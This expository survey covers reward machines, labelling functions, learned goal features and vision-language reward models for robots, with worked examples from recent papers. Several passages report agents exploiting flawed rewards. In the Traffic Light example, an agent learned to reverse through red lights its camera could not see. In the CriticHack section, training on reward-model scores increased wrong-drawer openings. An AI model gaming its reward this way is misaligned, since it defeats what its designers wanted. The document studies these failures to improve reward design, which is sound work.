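A proof about a network that steers a robot by the distance and direction to the sink doesn't cover how the robot gets those two numbers. Researchers who write goals for reinforcement learning agents in logic put the link between the environment and the terms of the goal in a separate component, the labelling function. After each step in the environment, it returns the propositions that are true at that step, such as "the cup is in the sink". Another component, the reward machine, takes these propositions and outputs the reward. Together they form the most explicit written correspondence in reinforcement learning between the state of the world and the reward, since anyone can inspect each link.

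### A reward machine for fetching gold

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for tasks with several stages. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a mining robot on a grid. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it digs up gold and then goes to the depot. Its position doesn't determine this reward, because arriving at the depot counts only if the robot already has gold. A reward machine supplies the missing memory:

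u₀ (no gold yet) —gold→ u₁ (has gold) —depot→ finished

Its parts are:

- a finite set of states U, with an initial state, here u₀
- a set of terminal states, here only "finished"
- a set of propositions, here gold and depot
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of true propositions
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that transition.

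| Machine state | Condition | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | gold is false | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | gold is true | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | depot is false | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | depot is true | finished | 1 |

The labelling function L(s, a, s′) gives the set of propositions that are true when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. In the example, gold is true when the robot digs in one of the four rightmost cells, and depot is true when the robot is in the bottom-left cell. If the robot walks to the right, digs and then walks to the depot, the labels are empty while it walks, {gold} when it digs and {depot} when it arrives. The machine moves to u₁ when the robot digs, and it finishes when the robot reaches the depot. If the robot goes to the depot first, the machine stays in u₀ and the reward is 0.

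When the state includes both the environment's state s and the machine's state u, the reward depends only on the latest step. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then learn a policy π(a | s, u), under which the agent looks for gold in u₀ and heads for the depot in u₁.

The reward machine contains no information about what gold is, just as STRIPS contained none about what boxes are. The labelling function gives the machine's symbols their meaning, as an interpretation function does in logic, except that the system runs the labelling function, so any mistake in it directly affects the reward.

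### From temporal logic to a machine

Designers can also write the goal as a formula and let a program build the machine. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, including F ("at some point") and G ("always"). Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, build their tasks from three patterns:

- F a ∧ F b: visit a and b, in any order.
- F(a ∧ F b): visit a, then b.
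- G ¬c: never visit c.

The mining task is F(gold ∧ F depot). One way to see how this becomes a machine is to let each machine state stand for the part of the task that remains. At the start, the whole formula remains, and a step without gold changes nothing. A step with gold leaves only F depot, and a later step at the depot leaves nothing. The two unfinished stages are u₀ and u₁. (The formula would also accept gold and depot at the same step, which the table doesn't, but this can't happen on the grid.)

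The number of states in a reward machine can grow quickly. For the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door, in any order", the machine needs eight states, one for each combination of places already visited. Umili and colleagues automatically translate formulas for such tasks into finite automata, which move between states as they read symbols, and then attach a reward to each state.

### When the agent can only estimate the labels

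The labelling function takes the true state of the world as its input. A program can look up that state in a simulator, but a kitchen robot has only its camera and a fallible cup detector. Li and colleagues therefore give the agent an estimator, which they call an abstraction model, in place of the true labelling function. It estimates the propositions or the reward machine's state from the history of observations and actions. The true labelling function still determines the rewards during training, but the trained agent acts without it.

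Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u), so the agent may be uncertain about the state of the world (s), its progress through the task (u), or both. They also prove that the choice of estimator doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because the estimates are computed from a history the agent already has. A good estimator can help only by making that behaviour easier to learn.

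Access to the true labels, however, can change the optimal behaviour if the world is partly hidden. In one of their proofs, a coin toss puts the world permanently into one of two states that look the same, and the agent earns 1 at each step if its action matches the state. An agent without labels can only guess. If a proposition is true in only one of the states, an agent that observes the labels can work out the state after its first action and match it at every later step.

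The agent needs some way to track its progress through the machine. Li and colleagues compare three:

| Method | What the estimator returns | How the agent tracks the machine's state |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | One guess about which propositions are true | It moves the machine as if the guess were correct. |
| Independent Belief Updating (IBU) | A probability for each possible set of true propositions | It keeps a probability for each machine state and updates these at every step as if the step's label were independent of earlier ones. |
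| Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) | A probability for each machine state, given the whole history | It uses the estimator's output directly. |

### Digging twice in the same place

On the mining grid, two cells near the depot contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. The robot estimates the probability that each cell contains gold, and its estimate for one of the pyrite cells is 0.6. A Naive agent rounds this up to "gold", so after one dig there its machine moves to u₁ and the agent leaves for the depot with worthless pyrite. The machine's state stays wrong for the rest of the episode.

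IBU keeps the uncertainty. If ũₜ(u) is the probability of machine state u at time t, and Mₜ(σ) is the estimated probability that σ is the set of true propositions, then

ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) Mₜ(σ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of u′ and σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u. Suppose the robot digs in a cell with an estimate of 0.3. The probability of u₁ rises from 0 to 0.3, which is correct. If the robot digs there again, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

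| Digs in the same cell | Probability of having gold, according to IBU | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so every dig there succeeds or every dig there fails. The figure 1 − 0.7ᵏ would be right for k different cells whose contents were independent. Like repeated digs in one cell, readings from three cameras that share one cup detector can't be treated as independent.

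For the mining task, Li and colleagues' version of TDM updates the probability only on the first dig in each cell. This works on a small grid, but a programmer can't list which judgements depend on each other in a world with infinitely many states. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, on histories paired with the true machine states.

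They also ask which methods could give the correct probabilities with the best possible estimator. All three can if the agent observes the full state of the world, but otherwise only TDM always can. Naive can't express a probability of one half. IBU can, but it can't undo that probability when later evidence contradicts it. Suppose the robot has dug in the 0.6 cell and a worker at the depot then tests the metal and finds pyrite. The probability of u₁ should drop to 0, but IBU can't lower it because the machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀.

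### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the methods on the mining grid and in three larger simulations. For each larger simulation, they trained the estimators on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true propositions and machine states. They compared the agents with an "oracle" that received the true labels, and with an agent that had a memory but no information about the machine.

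In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. It is penalised for running a red light, but only when it gets home. The camera faces forwards, so an agent that reverses through the intersection can't see the light. The light is usually red less than half the time, so the estimator's best single guess is "not red". The Naive agent learned to reverse through the intersection, even when the light was red. The IBU agent tracked the probability that it had run a red light, and learned to face the light and wait for green.

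Kitchen produced the opposite result. The agent has to make sure that the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are dealt with before it leaves the house, and each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done. While outside the kitchen, the IBU agent treated every step as a new 1/3 chance that a chore was done, so its estimated probability that the chore was done rose as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ and passed 0.98 after ten steps. It wandered outside and never did the chores. The Naive agent rounded 1/3 down to "not done", went in and finished them. Its estimate was wrong whenever a chore was already done, but it still led the agent into the kitchen, where it could check.

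In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three methods learned effective policies, although only TDM tracked the machine's state accurately on recorded random episodes. The estimates were least certain when the car was just close enough to a pillar to count as touching it, and the learning agents could avoid this by driving closer. An agent that chooses its own actions can therefore steer towards situations where its labels are reliable or, like the Naive driver, towards one where they are unreliable.

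TDM performed about as well as the oracle in all four environments, while the agent without the machine made little progress in any. But TDM needs the most from the designer, who must supply true machine states for training and train a new estimator for each task. Li and colleagues warn that it could do badly where some transitions are too rare to learn from.

They also tried a ready-made labeller, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can answer questions about images. They showed it pictures of the traffic grid and asked for the colour of the cell that contained the agent. On 100 recorded episodes, Naive and IBU tracked the machine's state almost as well with GPT-4o's answers as with a network trained on true labels. But no agent learned to act using these answers, so the test couldn't reveal whether an agent would find and exploit GPT-4o's mistakes. (Other researchers use such models to supply the reward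 itself, as the next section explains.)

### Learning the symbols from rewards

In *Neural Reward Machines*, the agent receives the machine but no labels, true or estimated. It might have the machine for "visit the pickaxe, then the door" without any information about what a pickaxe looks like. A neural network g takes the state, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each symbol. The rest of the calculation passes these probabilities through the machine:

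pₜ = g(sₜ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) qₜ₋₁Tᵢ

rₜ = qₜR

Here pₜ(i) is the probability of symbol i, and qₜ lists the probabilities of the machine's states. The matrix Tᵢ contains the machine's transitions for symbol i, and R converts state probabilities into reward probabilities. The middle line is the IBU update, except that the labels come from a network that is still learning.

Training adjusts g to bring the predicted rewards closer to those the agent received, while T and R stay fixed. Suppose the reward rises when the agent first enters a certain cell. At the start of the task, only the symbol "pickaxe" can produce this rise, so training pushes g to label images of that cell "pickaxe". The rewards therefore supervise the grounding, but people still write them, along with the machine and the list of symbols.

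This works only if the rewards are informative enough. With the eight-state machine, the network would learn almost nothing from a single reward at the end. Failed episodes would all have the same rewards, and a successful one would show only that the last place was the pickaxe, the lava or the door. Umili and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many transitions remain before the goal, which gives four reward levels for the eight states.

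They tested the method on a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. In one version the agent received its coordinates, and in the other it received a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. Over 10,000 training episodes, its rewards came close to those of an agent with an ordinary reward machine and the true labelling function, particularly in the version with coordinates. An agent with a recurrent network and no reward machine generally did much worse.

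### Swaps that no reward can reveal

Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe and the door in any order, and the network has learned to label the door "pickaxe" and the pickaxe "door". When the agent reaches the door, the machine registers a visit to the pickaxe, and one visit remains. When the agent reaches the pickaxe, the machine registers a visit to the door, and the task is complete. The predicted rewards match the actual rewards whatever route the agent takes, so further experience with this task cannot correct the swap.

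In Umili and colleagues' definition, a renaming α replaces each symbol with a symbol, possibly the same one. It is undetectable if, for every sequence of symbols x, the machine gives the same rewards for x and α(x). With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings. Their algorithm finds all the undetectable ones about a thousand times faster than checking every renaming individually.

| Task, with symbols a, b, c, d and e | Undetectable renamings | Where the number comes from |
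|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | 54 | a and b can swap (2 ways), and each of c, d and e can become any of those three (3³ ways) |
| Visit a, then b | 27 | a and b are fixed, and c, d and e are as above |
| Visit a, b and c in any order | 24 | a, b and c can change places (6 ways), and d and e can each become either of those two (2² ways) |
| Visit a, then b, and never c | 4 | a, b and c are fixed, and d and e can each become either of those two |

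Swapping two labels does no harm as long as the task stays the same, because the agent still makes the same visits and earns the same rewards. But if someone reuses the symbols in a new instruction, such as "the pickaxe, then the door", the agent goes to the door first. Similarly, a kitchen robot that learned "cup" and "bowl" by putting one of each in the sink might have the two labels swapped, and nobody would notice until the owner asked for only the cup.

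Another task can remove the ambiguity if it treats the symbols differently. "Visit a, then b" fixes a and b but leaves c, d and e interchangeable. "Visit c, then d" fixes c and d but leaves a, b and e interchangeable. Only the renaming that changes nothing is consistent with both tasks, so a single network trained on both would have to get all five symbols right.

This conclusion assumes that the agent has experienced every possible sequence and can only err by renaming the true symbols. With less varied experience, more renamings fit the data. A network can also base a symbol on something that isn't in the list, such as "white thing" instead of "cup", and a count of renamings doesn't include this mistake.

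### Learning the machine as well

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, also do without a hand-written machine. Their system starts with random values for g, T and R and adjusts all three to predict the rewards. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the result resembles an ordinary machine with definite transitions. People choose only the number of symbols and the number of machine states.

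On the same grid tasks, this system generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The advantage was clearest on tasks with places to avoid, probably because entering one brought an immediate penalty that was easy to learn from. Giving the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. The number of symbols was always set to the true number, five, which Dewidar and Umili acknowledge a designer often wouldn't know.

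The learned symbols are identified only by number. We could renumber the five symbols in any of 5! = 120 ways, change the machine's transitions to match, and get exactly the same predictions. To specify a new task in terms of pickaxes, someone first has to find out which symbol, if any, tracks the pickaxe. The reported training rewards don't show this, because an agent can earn them with symbols that match no single item.

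### Conditions on the raw state

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, drop the labelling function and attach a formula about the environment's own variables to each transition. In an office simulation, for example, the condition for being in a particular office might be

5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6,

where x and y are the robot's coordinates. If a person writes these formulas, the method gives exactly the same results as an ordinary reward machine, as Krug and Neider expected, since each formula does the work of a label. The written correspondence has moved from a separate function into the machine.

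A further version learns the conditions and the machine from rewards:

1. It starts with a machine that has a single state.
2. The agent acts, and the program compares the machine's rewards with the real ones.
3. If they differ, the program stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then finds the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards in every stored episode.
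4. The agent starts learning again with the new machine.

A person supplies a template for the solver to fill in, such as "each variable lies between two bounds", and sets how many conditions each machine state may have. Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true one if the agent experiences every sequence of states infinitely often and the template can express the true conditions.

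In one test, the robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On a grid, the program learned an equivalent reward machine and an optimal policy. When the robot could move continuously, the policy was good but not optimal, and the learned boundaries of the first office were off by up to 0.002 of a cell's width. An error this small rarely matters, and anyone can find it by reading the formula, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights.

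The method relies on input variables that are already meaningful, such as an object's coordinates. If a kitchen robot received the cup's coordinates, the solver could rediscover the rule that the cup is in the sink when its position falls within the sink's bounds. If the robot instead received a 64-by-64 colour image, its input would be 12,288 numbers, and no set of bounds on individual pixels could identify a cup that can appear anywhere in the image. Another component would first have to turn the pixels into coordinates, which is the harder part of connecting sensed features to goal features.

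### Learning the machine from noisy labels

A designer may have detectors for the relevant events but not know how the events make up the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine from unreliable labels without improving the labels themselves. People supply the propositions and a model of how often each sensor errs. The agent also finds out for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained incomplete, and these outcomes supervise the learning of the machine.

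Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt. In one example, two of the 108 cells in an office have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. If it detects coffee, the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65,

because there are so many cells without coffee that false alarms are about half as common as true detections.

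Prob-IRM turns each uncertain history into ten definite ones by sampling each proposition according to its probability. A program that learns logical rules then looks for a machine that explains the outcomes, with penalties for each unexplained history and each added rule. The penalty is larger for histories that occur often, so the program can ignore an occasional sensor error instead of building it into the machine. When the machine's predictions no longer fit the outcomes, Prob-IRM learns a new one.

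Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on errands in the office and on a continuous task in which a ball has to touch coloured balls in order. In the main tests, they set detections of the first required event to be correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM usually did about as well as an agent with a handwritten machine, though it took longer because it had to learn the machine first. An earlier method that treated its labels as certain did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. An agent with a recurrent network solved none of the office tasks reliably.

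With sensors at 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, but they began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Each additional place makes a labelling error more likely in a successful episode, and the program can't recover the task without enough error-free examples.

In one test, where all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. False detections gradually raised the estimated probability that the errand was finished, which could end the episode too soon. With the learned machine, that probability rose more slowly. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one for an agent with unreliable labels.

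Prob-IRM tracks progress with IBU, so it has the same fault as the mining robot. If the agent stays at the coffee machine, its estimated probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88, then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments. They point out that Li and colleagues' remedy needs perfect labels during training, and Prob-IRM is meant to work without them. Verginis and colleagues instead improve the labels by combining evidence from repeated visits to the same state, but in a continuous world an agent seldom returns to exactly the same state.

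Another weakness would remain even with perfect sensors. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office, and the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine. Every successful episode then includes both getting coffee and reaching the office, so a learner biased toward short reward machines keeps only "reach the office", which fits everything the agent has experienced. If someone opens a second door, the agent can walk in without coffee, and its reward machine will count the task as done.

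## Learning the goal's features from people, images and language

Reward machines work with propositions that are either true or false. Many things people care about come in degrees, such as how close a robot carries a full mug to a laptop. Researchers who want a robot to learn such preferences from people often write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

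Each feature φᵢ takes the state and returns a number, such as the mug's height above the table. The weight θᵢ sets how much that number matters and whether more of it is good or bad. The reward for a whole path is the sum of the rewards for its states. In the simplest arrangement, a designer writes the features and the robot learns only the weights.

### A mug, a laptop and a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee over somebody's laptop. The person pushes the arm away. The robot treats the push as evidence about its weights and updates them by the rule

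θ′ = θ + α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where Φ adds up each feature along a path and α sets the size of the step. (Bobu and colleagues write a minus sign, because their weights act as penalties.)

Suppose the robot has features for the mug's height and tilt but none for the laptop. Its planned path has ten points, all 0.5 m above the table, so the heights add up to 5.0. The person pushes the arm sideways, around the laptop, and happens to lower it to 0.4 m at five of the points, so the heights now add up to 4.5. With α = 1, the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.5, as if the person had asked for a lower mug.

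Next time, the robot carries the mug over the laptop at 0.4 m. The person pushes it away again, this time raising it to 0.5 m at five points. The sum of the heights rises from 4.0 to 4.5, and the weight returns to 0. After two corrections the robot has learned nothing about the laptop. More corrections won't help, because any two paths with the same heights and tilts earn the same reward, whether or not they cross the laptop.

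Corrections are ambiguous even when the robot has the right feature, because one push changes several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that reduced unintended learning by updating only the feature that changed most. In the example, height changes most, so a robot using this method would still make the same mistake.

### Teaching the feature directly

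Bobu and colleagues' remedy begins with a test of whether the robot's features can explain the correction at all. The robot assumes that people choose paths with probability

P(path) ∝ exp(β R(path)),

where β measures how well the robot's features account for what people do. Suppose the robot also has a fixed penalty for long paths, so that a detour around the laptop scores 1 lower than the direct route, whatever the weights on height and tilt. If β is 3, a person choosing between the two would take the detour about 5% of the time. If β is 0.1, the figure is about 48%. A person who does take the detour therefore lowers the robot's estimate of β. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting weights and asks the person to teach it a feature:

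1. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace.
2. The person repeats this in other directions and from other heights.
3. A small neural network learns a function from the state to a number between 0 and 1. The number should fall along every trace, and it should be about the same at all the starting points and about the same at all the end points.
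4. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and goes back to the original push. The push changed the new feature most, so the robot now updates that weight.

A few traces contain a lot of information, because each pair of states in a trace is a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. A demonstration of the whole task is harder to learn from, since it reflects all the features and their weights together.

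The network learned from either the positions of the robot's joints and the objects (27 numbers in all) or the orientation of the robot's hand, not from camera images. When the researchers supplied both, accidental correlations between positions and orientations made training surprisingly difficult, so they gave the network only the kind of input each feature needed. The person's traces therefore defined each feature using inputs the researchers had already selected.

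Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, who moved a simulated arm with a cursor. Each person gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, which required more room in front of the person than at the sides. The features learned from these traces were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). They were somewhat less accurate than features taught by an expert, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

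The researchers then combined the participants' features with an expert's corrections to learn complete rewards. These rewards were closer to the true ones than those a network learned from an expert's full demonstrations on a physical robot. But the researchers had told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people who are unhappy with a robot can work out which feature it lacks. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that anyone would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

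Later work extended the method. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) lets people teach every feature separately before they demonstrate the task, and *Environment Edits* adds traces in which objects move.

A robot may also have the right feature and still not know whether it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes the laptop at varying distances, either because the person doesn't mind or because it is hard to attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own attention level βᵢ:

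P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

The demonstrations depend only on the products βᵢθᵢ. A product near zero could mean that the feature is unimportant or that the person wasn't attending to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The robot can only ask about features on its list, so Merker and colleagues' method complements the search for missing features but can't replace it.

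### Images as goals

A person can also specify a goal by showing the robot a picture of the result. A robot that accepts many different pictures needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which chooses an action a based on the current state s and the goal g. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal for such an agent as a compact code, such as a vector computed from the picture, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The code by itself is an arbitrary list of numbers. It gets its meaning from the progress function, which defines success, and from the policy, which determines how the agent acts when given that code.

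For image goals, the usual progress function is a distance:

R(o, g) = −‖f(o) − f(g)‖

Here o is the current camera image, g is the goal image, and f turns an image into a vector. The simplest f uses the pixels themselves as the vector, but this works badly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the images are 64 × 64 greyscale pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the goal image shows a cup in the sink, covering 40 pixels.

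| Difference from the goal image | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| The cup is on the table, so 80 pixels differ by 0.5 | 80 × 0.5² = 20 |
| The cup is in the sink, but the whole room is darker by 0.1 | 4,096 × 0.1² ≈ 41 |
| The cup is in the sink, but the robot's arm is elsewhere, so 600 pixels differ by 0.5 | 600 × 0.5² = 150 |

The robot would gain much more by copying the arm's pose from the picture than by moving the cup.

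A learned f can do better. Researchers train some of these networks on videos of people or robots completing tasks, so that the distance reflects how much of the task remains. Lighting then matters less, because a room's brightness rarely changes as a task advances. The arm remains a problem, because in a successful video it usually moves along with the object and is a good guide to progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that such a distance can count a useful step as a setback, such as when the robot backs away to get a better grip. Some newer methods track the outlines of individual objects, which makes them sensitive to changes that a comparison of whole images would average away.

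Even with a better f, a goal image doesn't indicate which of its contents matter. A photograph of a cup in the sink, for example, also shows the curtains and the arm. A sentence can specify only that the cup should be in the sink and leave the rest open. Colas and colleagues give the example "find a red object or a wooden one", which no single picture could express.

### Sentences as goals

To use a sentence as a goal, the robot needs some way to compare words with images. CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from images with captions, has one network that turns text into a vector and another that does the same for images. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as a reward:

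R = (v_text · v_image) / (‖v_text‖ ‖v_image‖)

Researchers trained a simulated humanoid using only a reward from CLIP, based on prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips successfully 64% of the time, and it never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill, training failed with the standard plain graphics but succeeded after the researchers added realistic textures. Whether the reward tracked the goal thus depended on how closely the simulation resembled the photographs CLIP had learned from.

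Rocamonde and colleagues could improve the reward by adding a second sentence describing the default situation, such as "a humanoid robot". The program then gives less weight to image differences that don't lie along the direction from the default sentence to the goal sentence, so the person writing the sentences in effect specifies what the reward should ignore. Larger versions of CLIP also gave better rewards, and Baumli, Baveja and colleagues found the same trend in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023).

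### The reward models of 2026

Newer reward models judge a video of the robot's attempt instead of a single image, and they learn from recordings of robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models, trained on about 45,000 episodes scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. On a test of 2,831 episodes, the smaller model's average error was 0.85 points when trained with these examples and 1.45 without them. The larger model's error was 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested.

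Lee and colleagues then used the larger model's scores to train a physical robot arm on two tasks, with 20 trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots | 10% | 45% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. Its model learns to estimate progress in each frame and to choose which of two videos better fits an instruction, so it can also learn from failures that nobody has scored. In one test, training with Robometer's rewards raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, the same robot reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the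 wrong object.

Robometer had a milder form of the same fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, the robots opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and only the wrong drawer in 14%. The table shows the changes from these rates in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer only |
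|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement in every row. The wrong-drawer failures grew because of what they were competing with. In a common kind of training, which favours high scores but penalises departures from the original behaviour, the best policy obeys

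new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(k × score),

where k is larger the more strongly training favours high scores. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The remaining failures, most of which achieved little, averaged about 0.18. If we use these averages in place of the individual scores and set k = 2, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only had to prefer it to doing nothing useful.

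The usual test of a reward model's accuracy also hid the problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and leave a nearly identical decoy alone. Robometer gave higher scores to whichever cube came from one of two positions. When the decoy was in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the target was there, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Because the scores depended on position, the second result alone would have wrongly suggested that Robometer could tell the cubes apart by colour.

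Luo and colleagues' fix doesn't change Robometer. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. The wrong drawer then appears unmoved, so opening it earns no reward. With this reward, wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.9 points, while successes rose by 14.1. On a physical robot, policies trained this way opened only the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on Robometer's ordinary scores. But the program needs a written mapping from the instruction to the simulated objects it names, because Robometer's learned mapping lacks that distinction.

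### Contact, wording and hidden evidence

A reward model has to do more than choose the right object. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, asked 13 models whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part has made contact, none exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the strongest model the researchers could examine in detail tended to answer "success". Cropping the video to the decisive region raised the best model's score by about two points, so some of the errors came from how the video was framed.

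RoboReward 8B, which came first in its developers' own test, scored 0.62 on FailBench. The two tests require different judgements, but Navasardyan and colleagues were also able to compare five specialist models with the general-purpose models they were trained from, and all five did worse. Training for robot tasks can apparently make a model depend on features of one set of recordings.

Rewording an instruction can also be enough to change a model's judgement of the same behaviour from failure to success. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, where they scored 2,390 robot recordings under 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but models trained specifically to give rewards were.

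Scores given during an attempt may also fail to track the actual state of the task. Robometer labels frame t of a successful video of T frames with a progress of t/T, and a model could fit such labels by tracking elapsed time. It also trains on videos that run partly backwards, which makes this harder. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared 27 reward models on 1,117 videos, including some in which a robot achieved a result and then lost it. They found that the best final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts, but that scores during an attempt followed its general course more closely than the task's actual state.

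None of the 27 models' outputs showed when the view needed to determine the score was missing. If a pot hides the cup in the kitchen sink, such a model still returns a score, whereas a POMDP agent's belief state would represent the uncertainty.

### Robots that turn an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. It is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a sentence. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hardest part as combining scenes, objects and actions in complicated ways that go beyond the training examples. The owner of such a robot can tell it to treat the blue bowls like the cups, an instruction that Kirsh's can collector had no way to use. Whether the robot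 obeys depends on how strongly the words affect its movements.

Some VLAs tested in 2025 responded very little to changes in the instruction or to the removal of the object it named. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot reached for its usual place and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movements as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the object named in the instruction, and in nearly all cases the robot still went for the original one.

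These robots had done well on the ordinary tests. If a particular arrangement of objects always comes with the same task in training, a robot can choose the right movements from the arrangement alone, so it can succeed in training without learning to use the words. *Mantis* (2025) adds that training on robot data often overwrites the links between images and text that the model learned earlier.

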